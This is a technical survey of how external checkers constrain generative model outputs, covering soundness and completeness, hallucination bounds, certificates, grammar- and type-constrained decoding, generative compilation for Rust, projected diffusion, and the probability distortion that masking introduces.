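# Constraining generative model outputs with external checkers: methods and limits

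## What a checker is and what a program can decide

A generative model produces text, code, mathematical proofs or other objects by sampling at random from a probability distribution learned from many examples. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are the most familiar kind. Their output usually reads well and is often right, but random sampling does not guarantee either. Engineers therefore add external checkers, which are separate procedures that test what the model (the *generator*) has produced, or is about to produce, and accept it, reject it or score it. Examples include a compiler that rejects programs with type errors and a few lines of code that redo a sum. What a checker can guarantee depends first on whether any program can compute the fact being checked, and then on how reliable the checker is.

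### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it draws a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

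No step in this loop checks whether the text is true. Training makes common patterns probable, and a false sentence can follow a common pattern as closely as a true one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

Their explanation starts by dividing all plausible strings into valid ones, V, and errors, E. A generator that produced only valid strings would in effect have to tell the two sets apart, so generating is in a sense at least as hard as classifying. To make this exact, they turn the model into a classifier: it counts a string as valid when the model gives it more than a threshold probability. On a test made half of valid strings and half of errors, this classifier has some error rate, err_c. The generator's own error rate, err,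 then obeys

err ≥ 2 · err_c − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and is small after ordinary training on text. For birthdays the middle term is small too, since each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn it nearly perfectly. Birthdays follow none. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur there only once, one should expect a model fresh from that training to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, in faultless English.

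A hypothetical program uses a language model to write chess commentary. For one position, it prints three sentences: "White is a knight ahead. Black threatens mate in two. White's position is uncomfortable." Commentators often write such sentences, so the model may give them a high probability whether or not they are true of this board.

### Soundness, completeness and error rates

A checker tests an output against a specification, which is a precise statement of what counts as valid. For "White is a knight ahead", the specification might require that White have one more knight than Black and that the rest of the material be equal, or it might require only the extra knight. If White has an extra knight but Black has three extra pawns, the claim fails the first specification and passes the second. A program can't determine which meaning is intended, so a person has to choose the specification.

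A checker is *sound* if it accepts only valid outputs, and *complete* if it accepts every valid output. Suppose a checker for the invented program tests the claim "Black can force mate" by searching six moves ahead, and accepts only when it finds a forced mate. It is sound because every mate it finds is real, but it is not complete because it rejects the claim when the shortest mate takes seven moves. A cruder checker that rejects commentary only when it names a nonexistent square, such as j9, is complete because it accepts all true commentary, but it also accepts nearly all false commentary. Either property is easy to get alone, by rejecting everything for soundness or accepting everything for completeness, so what matters is how much of one a designer must give up for the other.

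A *false positive* is a wrong output that the checker accepts, and a *false negative* is a right output that it rejects. Real checkers produce both. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that a checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". They also report an audit that found a checker accepting answers off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. The false positive rate is a share of the wrong outputs, and the false negative rate is a share of the right ones. One study in the survey tested two checkers on 500 mathematics problems. The rule-based checker had a false negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives, while a language model had a false negative rate of 16.2% and a false positive rate of 33.6%.

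Users mostly care about a different number, *precision*, which is the share of accepted outputs that are correct. It depends on the generator as well as the checker. Suppose a checker with a false positive rate of 5% and no false negatives tests 1,000 outputs. If 900 are correct, it accepts those and 5 wrong ones, for a precision of 99.4%. If only 100 are correct, the same checker accepts those and 45 wrong ones, and precision drops to 69%.

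The literature uses "soundness" for both a measured rate and a guarantee. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) measures its checker's soundness by counting false positives on a test set. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) draws on the theory of interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it does not trust. The paper requires a limit on the chance of accepting each false claim, whatever strategy the prover follows. An average over a test set gives no such limit. If a generator can try many times, or if training has adapted it to the checker, its outputs stop resembling the test set, and a gap in the checker that affected one in a thousand test cases may let through most of the accepted errors.

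### Where a checker can act

Designers can attach a checker at each step of generation, to the finished output, or to the training signal.

A checker that acts at each step rules out tokens before they enter the text. If the board shows White a knight up and the text so far reads "White is a knight", the checker permits "ahead" and blocks "behind". This requires a *prefix checker*, which decides whether an unfinished output can still be completed into a valid one. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) give a toy example in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, where a generator picks each of D binary digits by a fair coin toss and the only valid string is all zeros. On average, generating whole strings until one passes takes D · 2^D calls to the generator, while testing each digit and redrawing it until it passes takes 2D. For twenty digits, that is about 21 million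 calls compared with 40.

A prefix checker has to account for every possible continuation. Botta and colleagues use the knapsack problem to show how much harder generating a valid output can be than checking one. The problem is to pick numbers from a list of whole numbers so that they add up to a target. Checking a finished selection only requires adding it up. Before any number has been picked, a prefix checker would have to know whether any selection works, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known method answers the question quickly for every list.

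A checker applied to the finished output only has to judge complete objects. Most existing checkers can therefore be used this way, including unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs. When the checker rejects an output, the surrounding software must sample again, ask for a repair or give up. Only outputs that pass are released, so if the checker is sound, every released output is valid, however poor the generator. A correct prefix checker gives the same assurance for every text it allows to finish.

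Training with a checker offers no such assurance. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the trainer samples several answers to a problem, the checker gives each a 1 or a 0, and the trainer updates the model to make answers that scored above the group's average more probable. The model may later be used without the checker, and the only effects left are then a change in how often it is right and a shift towards whatever the checker wrongly accepted. Developers also use checkers to select training examples from a model's own output. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that false positives then enter the training data as mislabelled examples.

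### Three kinds of claim

All of this presupposes that some program can test the claim, and the invented commentary was chosen to show how unevenly that holds.

Once the specification is fixed, a program can check the claim "White is a knight ahead" directly by counting the pieces. It can also check directly whether a move is legal or whether a bishop attacks a given square.

A program can check the claim "Black threatens mate in two" by searching through possible moves. The claim means that if White did nothing, Black would have a move after which every White reply allows mate. With about thirty legal moves in a position, a plain search runs through 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 lines, which is easy for a modern computer. Mate in ten involves nineteen single moves and 30^19 lines, more than 10^28. Chess engines prune most of that tree, but at some length they have to stop searching and estimate.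 For long claims the check is therefore partial, since an engine can confirm a mate by finding it but can't refute the claim just by failing to find one.

There is no agreed procedure for deciding whether the chess claim "White's position is uncomfortable" is true. Two masters can disagree about it even if neither has miscalculated. An engine's score does not settle it, because a position that is equal under perfect play may still be hard for a human to defend.

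Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, had to make these distinctions in a real system. Their ACT-Eval splits chess commentary into single claims and has a language model test each one with chess tools. According to one comment, a queen move to e4 centralised the queen, attacked the bishop on b4 and prepared to enter along the e-file. The tools showed that the queen was centralised but did not attack b4, and that a pawn blocked the file. Engine search tests claims about outcomes, such as winning material. A claim that a move is merely threatened passes if the move would be legal, though someone else might well have chosen a different rule. The factual score excludes talk of pressure or initiative.

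GPT-5.4 was wrong on 22.0% of the claims that tools could test when it wrote unaided, and on 9.2% when it could consult the tools while writing. A language model judged the claims from the evidence, and it sometimes misread correct tool output. ACT-Eval missed 21% of the 29 claims that four human players had all confidently marked wrong.

A program can also decide whether a word applies if someone gives the word a computable definition. Lichess, an online chess site, calls a move a blunder when it lowers the player's estimated chance of winning by more than 30 percentage points. A checker can test whether a move meets that definition, but not whether a commentator would call it a blunder. Hebbar and colleagues left out moves that lowered the chance of winning by 10 to 20 points, because human annotators routinely disagree with the engine about them.

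### Rice's theorem and certificates

Chess is finite, so only time and memory limit what a checker can decide about it. When the output is a computer program, some questions about it have no general procedure, however much time and memory are available. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, concerns properties of what a program does, not how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

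Suppose a program S could always decide whether another program computes squares. For any program A and input i, we can write a program T that, given a number n, first runs A on i and then returns n². T computes squares if A halts on i, and otherwise never returns anything. Running S on T would therefore determine whether A halts on i. Alan Turing had already shown that no program can do this in general, so S cannot exist. The same argument applies to functions other than squaring.

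A checker that always finishes therefore cannot be both sound and complete for such a property across all programs. It can still decide correctly for many particular programs, or for all programs in a restricted language. Where wrong acceptances are dangerous, designers usually keep the checker sound and let it reject some good programs.

The kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, lets users load small programs called eBPF programs after a built-in verifier has established that they are safe. The verifier also rejects some safe programs, less because of Rice's theorem than because more exact methods would run too long inside the kernel and add too much code to it. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes one such program, which writes up to 800 bytes into an 800-byte buffer and then lets a second write fill whatever space remains. The second write never goes past byte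 800, but the verifier tracks its starting point and its length as separate ranges, each from 0 to 800. It adds them to get a possible endpoint of 1,600 and rejects the program.

The usual way around both obstacles is to make the generator supply a *certificate*, which is extra information that makes the correctness of this one output easy to check. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) gives the example of the greatest common divisor. Given 1,071 and 462, a certifying program returns 21 together with the numbers −3 and 7. The checker doesn't examine how the program found its answer, and only confirms that 21 divides both inputs and that −3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21. Any common divisor of the inputs must divide the left-hand side, and therefore 21, so no common divisor can be larger than 21.

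The invented chess program could likewise supply, along with "Black threatens mate in two", Black's first move and a mating answer to each White reply. The checker would list the legal replies itself, so that none is missed, and follow about thirty lines instead of 27,000. Language models already write programs together with certificates. *P³* (2026) explains that in some verification systems the certificate is a set of annotations from which a solver completes the proof, and in others it is an explicit proof for a proof assistant to check. If the checker is sound, a bad certificate leads to a rejection and never to a false acceptance.

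The guarantee then depends on the checker being correct. From about 1995, the developers of one graph-algorithm library rewrote all its algorithms to produce certificates, and in *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) they argued that their checkers were simple enough to be evidently correct. That argument does not hold for larger checkers. One project added certificates to the Linux verifier. An untrusted solver outside the kernel finds a proof that the unsafe case cannot arise (33 steps for the buffer example), and a checker inside the kernel goes through it. This allowed programs that the verifier had wrongly rejected to be accepted, but the checker was about five thousand lines of C. When Cai and colleagues tried to describe it formally, they found 13 bugs, including proof steps whose conclusions the checker accepted without examining them, and they showed that forged certificates could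 get unsafe programs past it. Their replacement, Keel, has a machine-checked soundness proof. It accepted every test certificate that the old checker had accepted, plus 16 valid ones that the old checker had refused, and it rejected the forgeries. Its users still have to trust the C compiler and the part of the kernel that writes down what the certificate must prove.

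## Enforcing constraints step by step during generation

A prefix checker runs inside the sampling loop. Before drawing each token, the software sets to zero the probability of every token that cannot lead to a valid output, a method called constrained decoding or masking. This is now routine for JSON, a text format for exchanging data between programs, and adds little time. Programming languages are much harder to handle, because whether an unfinished program can still become valid depends on what its names refer to. With these languages, a checker that is slightly too strict can make the output worse than using no checker.

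### The masking loop

Suppose the invented chess program has to fill in the name of a square. The regular expression `[a-h][1-8]` matches all 64 names, each a letter from a to h followed by a digit from 1 to 8. The engine, the software that enforces the constraint, first compiles this expression into a finite automaton, a machine that reads text one character at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. This one has three states: nothing read, letter read, and finished. If an automaton has states from which it can never finish, the engine removes them, so any text that leads to a remaining state can still become a valid output.

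At the first step the model might give "the" a probability of 0.50, "e4" 0.20, "e" 0.15, "j" 0.10 and "d5" 0.05. The engine runs each token through the automaton, which has no transition for "the" or "j". The engine sets those two probabilities to zero and divides the others by their sum, 0.40, so "e4" rises to 0.50, "e" to 0.375 and "d5" to 0.125. It then draws a token, and the automaton advances. After "e", the automaton is in its second state and allows only single digits from 1 to 8. After "e4", it has finished and allows only the end marker.

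*Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) gives the general definition. If L is the set of valid outputs and x the text so far, the allowed tokens are

c(x) = { v : xvy is in L for some text y }.

The engine adds a mask to the model's raw scores before the software turns them into probabilities. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) writes the mask as 0 for each allowed token and −∞ for every other token. Adding −∞ to a token's score makes its probability exactly zero. Since the vocabulary is finite, the engine can work out the allowed tokens for each state in advance, so masking takes one table lookup per step.

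A finite automaton cannot track brackets nested to arbitrary depth, and JSON objects can be nested without limit. For such formats, the designer writes a context-free grammar, a set of rules that may refer to themselves. The engine compiles the grammar into a pushdown automaton, which has states and a stack. It adds an entry to the stack for each opening bracket and removes one for each closing bracket. Most users instead supply a JSON schema, which lists the fields an object must have and the type of each, and the engine translates it into a grammar.

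An exact mask, like any correct prefix checker, lets only valid outputs finish. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that this does not guarantee that generation ends or that the result means the right thing. For example, a mask can ensure that the chess program names a real square, but not that the bishop is on it. Rescaling probabilities one token at a time also distorts the probabilities of whole outputs, but the outputs remain valid.

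### Tokens that straddle grammar symbols

The square example was easy because the automaton read single characters. For programming languages and data formats, a lexer usually groups characters into symbols such as numbers, names and punctuation marks, and a parser then checks the order of the symbols. A language model's tokens don't line up with either characters or symbols, because their boundaries come from statistics of the training text. One token may close a quotation, close an object and add a comma, spanning three symbols, and a long name may take four tokens. Some tokens hold only part of a character, since many non-Latin characters occupy several bytes and a token can end between them.

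Outlines, an early engine, dealt with this by building a finite-state machine whose steps are whole tokens. According to an early blog post from the vLLM project, which develops open-source software for running language models, building the machine was slow, and all other requests in the same batch had to wait while the engine built it for one request. The post also reported that full grammars ran much more slowly than JSON schemas and sometimes crashed vLLM.

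*XGrammar* (2024) describes an engine that uses a pushdown automaton over bytes, so a token can begin or end anywhere. The engine is fast because it sorts tokens beforehand by whether their validity depends on the contents of the automaton's stack. Inside a JSON string, for example, an ordinary word is always valid, but a token that closes the string, an object and a list is valid only if the string is in an object inside a list. XGrammar stores the results for tokens that don't depend on the stack and checks the rest during generation, while the graphics processor runs the model. In tests under load, vLLM's time per token improved up to fivefold when XGrammar replaced Outlines.

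Compiling ahead of time no longer helps when the grammar is not known until a request arrives. *XGrammar-2* (2026) addresses this problem in agents, models that call outside tools, where requests bring new grammars while the system is running. A third engine, llguidance, relies less on stored tables. According to *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026), it derives each mask from an Earley parser, which tracks every way the grammar could account for the text so far and updates as the text grows.

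llguidance can also skip work. When the schema permits only one continuation, such as the name of a required field, the engine writes it without running the model. In a test of six JSON extractions in *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026), llguidance wrote 28% of the tokens in this way, and the total time with a model of two billion parameters fell from 3.34 to 2.41 seconds. Complex grammars remain expensive. *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026) reduces their cost by grouping tokens that the grammar treats alike and checking one representative of each group, which made generation up to 7.5 times faster for single requests.

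### From syntax to types

In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) examined programs that six open models had written in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript in which values have declared types. Only 6% of the compilation errors were syntactic, and the other 94% came from type checking, for example from passing a number to a function that expects text. A context-free grammar cannot express type rules like this one because they depend on what the program declared earlier.

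An ordinary compiler is no help during generation because it rejects nearly every unfinished program. Mündler and colleagues therefore built a prefix checker for types. In one of their examples, `num` is declared as a number and the unfinished program ends in `parseInt(num`. The function `parseInt` needs text as its first argument. A syntax checker would allow the continuation `, 10)`, which CodeLlama 34B wrote, but the program would not compile. The prefix checker must reject this continuation but allow `.toString()`, which converts the number to text.

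The checker reads the program character by character and records each declared name with its type. Whenever an expression is incomplete, it searches for a path to the required type in a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations. From "number", the edge `toString` leads to "function that returns text", and calling that function leads to "text", the required type here, so the checker permits `.toString`. It rejects a comma, because the comma would end the argument while it is still a number.

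Some operations yield ever more deeply nested function types, so a full search might never stop. To avoid this, the checker ignores types above a certain complexity. It remains sound but is incomplete, so it blocks some valid programs. It also covers only part of the language, and has about 11,000 lines of Python, while the TypeScript compiler has more than 427,000.

When Mündler and colleagues ran this search for every token in the vocabulary at each step, every task hit a five-minute time limit. Their loop instead draws one token and checks it. If the token fails, the loop sets its probability to zero and draws again, which gives each valid token the same chance as full masking would. With the smallest model, the first draw passed 99.4% of the time. Generation still took 39% longer on HumanEval and 52% longer on MBPP, two standard collections of short programming tasks.

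Type constraints removed 75% of the compilation errors on HumanEval and 56% on MBPP when models wrote programs from a description. Perfect syntax checking would have removed 9% and 5%. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% in relative terms, since code that compiles can still do the wrong thing. That gain was largest, at 37%, when models repaired programs that had failed to compile.

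Most of the remaining errors came from programs that the model never finished writing. In one case, CodeLlama 34B started to call `.sort` on a number, which TypeScript does not allow. The checker blocked the call, and the model generated `.toString` instead, then kept chaining string operations until it ran out of time.

### Constraining syntax trees instead of text

Mündler and colleagues wrote their checker by hand for one type system, and much of the work was relating type rules to strings of characters. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates writing the rules from relating them to strings. The user supplies a grammar and one or more *pruners*, which are functions that remove unwanted programs from a set of programs. Pruners work on syntax trees, the branching structures that a parser builds from text, and ChopChop translates between these trees and the text.

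ChopChop's introductory task is to write a sum of odd numbers whose total is even. ChopChop treats a prefix as the set of all syntax trees that its completions could produce. One pruner removes trees that contain even numbers, and another removes trees whose total is odd. Suppose the model has written `1+2` and its two most likely next tokens are `+` and `2`. If the model adds `+`, the 2 is a finished number in every tree, so the first pruner removes them all and ChopChop rejects the token. If the model adds `2`, the number is 22 so far but may still become 221, and 1 + 221 is even. Some trees remain after both pruners, so ChopChop allows the token.

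These sets are usually infinite. ChopChop stores each as a finite structure that refers back to itself, much as one can define a sum as "a number, or a sum plus a number". Pruners transform the structure without listing its members, and a final check determines whether any members remain.

ChopChop can also enforce constraints unrelated to types. In one experiment, three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters had to rewrite short expressions into equivalent ones, in 50 runs each. None succeeded in any run without constraints or with only a grammar, but with ChopChop they succeeded 33, 43 and 42 times. Part of that gap is due to formatting, because the unconstrained models often added explanations, and any extra words counted as failure. When the prompt asked for markers around the code, two of the models succeeded 13 times each without constraints, compared with 41 and 38 times with ChopChop.

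On TypeScript, ChopChop's pruner makes the opposite trade-off. It keeps every well-typed program but lets some dead ends through, which a check of the finished program then catches. The evaluation counted how often the code compiled in 360 runs per model. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B succeeded 214 times without constraints, 274 times with the type pruner, and only 126 times with the grammar alone. The grammar covered a small fragment of TypeScript, so the engine blocked a good deal of code that would have compiled, even though the prompt told the models to stay within that fragment. The tool by Mündler and colleagues, which covers a larger fragment, succeeded 337 times.

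Enforcing constraints step by step is slow. On TypeScript, the delay was 107 to 173 milliseconds per token for a model that needs 81 milliseconds to produce one, though Nagy and colleagues consider this a very minor drawback.

### When the checker rejects valid programs

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) directly studied the harm from incomplete checkers in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*. "Alignment" here means agreement between the model's habits, the checker and the target language. They used the same six models as Mündler and colleagues to generate programs with and without that group's type checker, at three temperatures (temperature controls how random the sampling is). Each model attempted the 159 HumanEval tasks ten times per setting, and the weakest and strongest also attempted 390 MBPP tasks, for a total of about 104,000 programs. A program failed if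 it took more than 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens.

Unconstrained generation produced more programs that passed their tests in every configuration except two, where the difference was not statistically significant. This seems to contradict the earlier gains. The table gives the percentage of HumanEval tasks solved in each study, with the 2026 figures at temperature 0.1.

| Model | 2025, no constraint | 2025, failures redone under constraint | 2026, no constraint | 2026, constraint throughout |
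|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.1 | 30.2 | 35.7 | 32.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.6 | 58.3 | 58.4 | 50.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.5 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 67.6 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 68.9 | 71.1 | 74.8 | 68.0 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 41.0 | 43.4 | 50.3 | 46.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 79.6 | 81.8 | 82.3 | 72.3 |

The column headings suggest why the results differ. Mündler and colleagues first generated each program without constraints, kept it if it compiled, and otherwise generated it again under the type checker. They did this to imitate a checker that supports the whole language. But this procedure can't lower the score, because it replaces only programs that already count as failures. It also never applies the checker to valid programs that use features the checker doesn't support. Biagiola and colleagues applied the checker from the first token, so they lost those programs.

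The checker rejected 982 (23%) of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without constraints. One counted palindromes by calling a function, `isPalindrome`, that it defined further down, which TypeScript permits but the checker does not support. Under constraint, the model wrote `is`, the checker blocked `Palindrome`, and the model completed the name as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether something is not a number. The model then defined a helper function that it never called. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases, the same kind of blocking sent the model into a loop until it ran out of time. For Qwen 2.5 32B, timeouts and the token limit account for at most 3.5 of the ten points lost, and most of the loss came from checker crashes and finished programs that failed.

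Biagiola and colleagues also retrained two of the models to write code that the checker accepts. Retraining raised Qwen's constrained score on HumanEval from 72.3% to 77.6%, but the retrained model scored higher without constraints, at 82.0%.

They then tested a complete checker on TOML, a simple configuration file format whose syntax a grammar can describe in full. On 100 tasks, each repeated ten times, enforcing the full grammar raised exact matches with the reference file from 31.3% to 48.1% for Gemma 2 2B and from 40.3% to 41.3% for Qwen 2.5 32B. Qwen3-Coder-Next, a newer model with 80 billion parameters, which made almost no syntax errors even without the grammar, stayed at 62.5%.

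Small restrictions on this grammar had uneven effects. Forbidding comments changed almost nothing. Forbidding the space before an equals sign, so that `foo= 1` was legal and `foo = 1` was not, cut the 80-billion-parameter model's score from 62.5% to 1.9%, mostly through timeouts. That space carries no information, but the model nearly always writes it, so forbidding it pushed the model into text unlike anything it had learned to continue. The harm from an incomplete checker therefore depends more on how often the model would otherwise write what the checker forbids than on how much of the language the checker omits.

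A complete grammar is worth enforcing from the first token, especially with a small model. A partial type checker is safer as a fallback, used only after the compiler has rejected code the model generated without constraints.

### Compiling unfinished programs

Even a perfect mask can't change earlier tokens, and by the time a token fails, the mistake may be several lines back. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) shows this with Rust, whose compiler enforces strict rules about memory.

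In their example, a model writes a function that removes a header from a message and formats the rest for a log. The function's second line, `let tag = &msg[..HEADER_SIZE];`, makes `tag` a reference to the header inside the message, not a copy. The third line deletes the header. The fourth begins `let prio = tag.` to read the header. Rust forbids changing a value while a reference to it is still in use, so the program can't compile.

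The error isn't unavoidable until the full stop. Before that, `tag` could still be the start of a longer name, such as a function defined later. A constrained decoder would block the full stop and force the model to invent such a name. The sensible repair is to copy the header on line two, but the decoder can no longer go back and change that line.

Generative compilation turns the unfinished program into a complete one and gives it to the ordinary compiler. The software drops the incomplete assignment but keeps the use of `tag`, as the statement `&tag;`. Where the function must return text, it adds a placeholder call to a function that can stand for a value of any type, and then it adds the closing brace. The compiler reports the conflict between the reference and the deletion. The software translates the positions in the error message back to the original text and gives the model the message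 along with its partial program. The model gets this feedback four and a half lines earlier than it would if compilation waited for the end of the function. It then starts again and copies the header on line two.

This method needs different guarantees than a mask does. A mask must be sound, because a dead end can't be undone once the mask accepts it. Here, an overlooked dead end does little harm, since a later check or the final compilation will find it. A false alarm is worse, because the model then throws away good code. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues therefore designed the closing step to be complete, so that it never causes the rejection of a program that could still succeed. They gave a machine-checked proof of this for a small core language based on Rust, and an informal argument for each feature of real Rust.

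Some compiler errors depend on code that does not exist yet. A call to a function defined later in the program, the case the TypeScript checker could not handle, looks like an error until the definition appears. The software suppresses such errors until the file is complete. This avoids false alarms but delays the detection of some real errors. In the slowest quarter of detections, nine in ten involved names or functions that might still have appeared.

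The experiments used seven models and two kinds of task: translating C libraries into Rust, and writing small utilities with library functions that had recently changed. Without feedback, 65.9% of the outputs failed to compile. Letting the models try again after receiving compiler messages on finished files reduced this to 20.7%, and adding feedback during generation reduced it to 13.1%. The reports made during generation were also shorter, averaging 5.5 error messages instead of 13.8, since an early mistake had less time to cause others. The extra time over plain generation fell from 233 to 135 seconds per task.

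Correctness improved less evenly. Early feedback gave the best test results in 11 of 14 combinations of model and task. GLM 5.2 rose from 53.3% to 71.7% on the changed libraries, while the smallest model, Qwen 3.5 9B, fell from 48.3% to 41.7%, though the drop was not statistically significant. Weaker models often repeated the same faulty beginning after reading the message.

The study does not compare generative compilation with constrained decoding because nobody had built a constrained decoder for Rust. The closing step took about 5,000 lines of code, while a decoder would have to reproduce much of a compiler front end of some 600,000 lines. Generative compilation also works with commercial models that return only text, whereas masking requires access to the probabilities.

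### Projection in diffusion models

Diffusion models, which produce images, movements and designs, start from random numbers and remove a little noise from the whole object at each of many steps. Because they don't generate from left to right, there is no prefix to check or list of tokens to mask. Software can instead enforce the constraint by *projection*, moving the object after each step to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint.

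Christopher, Baek and Fioretto introduced this approach in *Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models* (2024). If C is the set of objects that satisfy the constraint, one step is

x ← P_C( x + γ·s(x) + √(2γ)·z ).

Here s(x) is the model's estimate of the direction in which objects become more probable, γ is the step size, z is fresh random noise, and P_C(y) is the point of C closest to y. Suppose a point on a robot's path must stay within 4 metres of the robot's base at (0, 0), and a step puts the point at (3, 4), 5 metres away. Projection moves it back to (2.4, 3.2), 4 metres away. Projecting once at the end would also satisfy the constraint, but projecting at every step lets the model adjust the rest of the path to fit the corrected point.

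The guarantee depends on computing the projection accurately. If C is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, the nearest point in C is unique and often easy to compute. The set of paths that avoid an obstacle is not convex, so a numerical solver may stop at a poor solution or find none.

Diffusion models can also generate text, filling in the tokens of a sequence in no particular order. Biagiola and colleagues mention two recent proposals for enforcing grammars on these models. A checker for such a model has to determine whether the remaining gaps, wherever they are, can still be filled to produce valid text.

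## What masking does to probabilities and accuracy

Masking keeps outputs valid but changes how often the model produces each one. The natural baseline is the *conditional distribution*, the model's own distribution restricted to valid outputs and rescaled to sum to one. Software can sample from it by generating whole outputs without a mask and discarding the invalid ones. Masking gives different probabilities and may favour outputs that the model would rarely write by itself. Researchers disagree about whether this makes answers less accurate, partly because they compare masking with different alternatives and count correct answers differently.

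### The five-bit example

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, illustrate the distortion with a model that writes five binary digits and picks each by a fair coin toss. Each of the 32 possible strings has probability 1/32. The grammar allows only 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1, so the conditional distribution gives each of these 17 strings a probability of 1/17.

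The mask changes nothing at the first step, since both 0 and 1 can begin a valid string, so the model writes 0 half the time. After that 0, the mask blocks every 1, so the output must be 00000. That string has a probability of 1/2 under masking, more than eight times its probability under the conditional distribution. The 16 strings that start with 1 share the other half, at 1/32 each.

The mask gives the wrong probabilities because it accounts only for whether a valid ending exists, not how likely one is. The unmasked model always finishes validly after a 1, but does so with probability only 1/16 after a 0. The exact correction multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the unmasked model would finish validly after it, then rescales the results to sum to one. This gives 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32 for 0 and 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 for 1, which rescale to the correct probabilities of 1/17 and 16/17.

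In general, let h(x) be the probability that the model, continuing freely from the text x, ends with a valid output. By Bayes' rule, the correct probability of the next token v is

p(v | x, valid) = p(v | x) · h(xv) / h(x).

Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, identify this as a Doob h-transform, a standard way of conditioning a random process on a future event. They prove that masking gives the correct probabilities at a step only if h is the same for every allowed token, and that the ratio of the highest h to the lowest limits the distortion. In the five-bit example that ratio is 16. In one of their examples, a model starts with "a" 60% of the time and "b" 40% of the time. It has a 10% chance of finishing validly after "a" and a 1% chance after "b". Masking leaves "b" at 40%, while the conditional distribution gives it about 6%.

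Computing h exactly is intractable for a real model. The grammar alone determines whether a valid continuation exists, but h also depends on the probability the model assigns to each continuation, and the only general way to find that is to run the model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible ten-token continuations.

### Approximating the correction

Discarding invalid outputs avoids computing h, but is often too slow. In one test, only 2 of 500 unmasked outputs satisfied the grammar (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025, *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*). Other methods keep the mask and correct its probabilities approximately. Researchers usually measure the remaining error by the KL divergence, an average of the logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities, which is zero when the distributions agree. In the five-bit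 example, the KL divergence between the conditional distribution and the masked one is 0.47.

Adaptive sampling (ASAp) estimates h from the dead ends it meets while sampling. It starts by assuming that every allowed prefix will lead to a valid output, and after each sample it subtracts the probability of the invalid continuations it has found. In the five-bit example, a single sample of 00000 would expose all the dead ends, but real grammars have far too many prefixes for this to work quickly. According to Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, ASAp may need thousands of samples before it starts to converge, and its estimates can get worse in the meantime. On the task just mentioned, writing test scripts for the database program SQLite, its divergence after 100 samples was higher than that of plain masking.

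Their own method is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which improves an output through repeated random changes. It starts from a masked output, cuts it at a random point and generates the rest again under the mask. It then accepts the new output with probability

min(1, P(new) · q(old | new) / (P(old) · q(new | old))),

where P is the model's unmasked probability and q is the probability of proposing one output from the other. The unknown total probability of all valid outputs cancels out of this ratio, so the software never needs it.

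Suppose the chain in the five-bit example regenerates the whole string at each step. If the current string is 00000 and the proposal is 10110, the ratio is 16, so the chain always moves. In the opposite direction the ratio is 1/16, so the chain moves on average once in 16 proposals. One step reduces the probability of 00000 from 50% to 27%, and ten steps reduce it to 5.9%, which equals 1/17 to two significant figures.

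On benchmark tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, ten steps of the Markov chain reduced the measured divergence by a factor of two to five compared with plain masking, depending on how the method chose the cutting point. Regenerating the whole output at each step reduced it most. Ten steps also require up to ten further generations per output. The practical test was *fuzzing*, which looks for bugs by running a program on many varied inputs. Within an hour, the fuzzer reached 28.3% of the branches in SQLite's code when it started from masked outputs and 33.7% when it started from the Markov chain's outputs. The variant with the best coverage was furthest from the conditional distribution, though the variants differed little, so outputs closer to the model's own distribution are not necessarily more useful.

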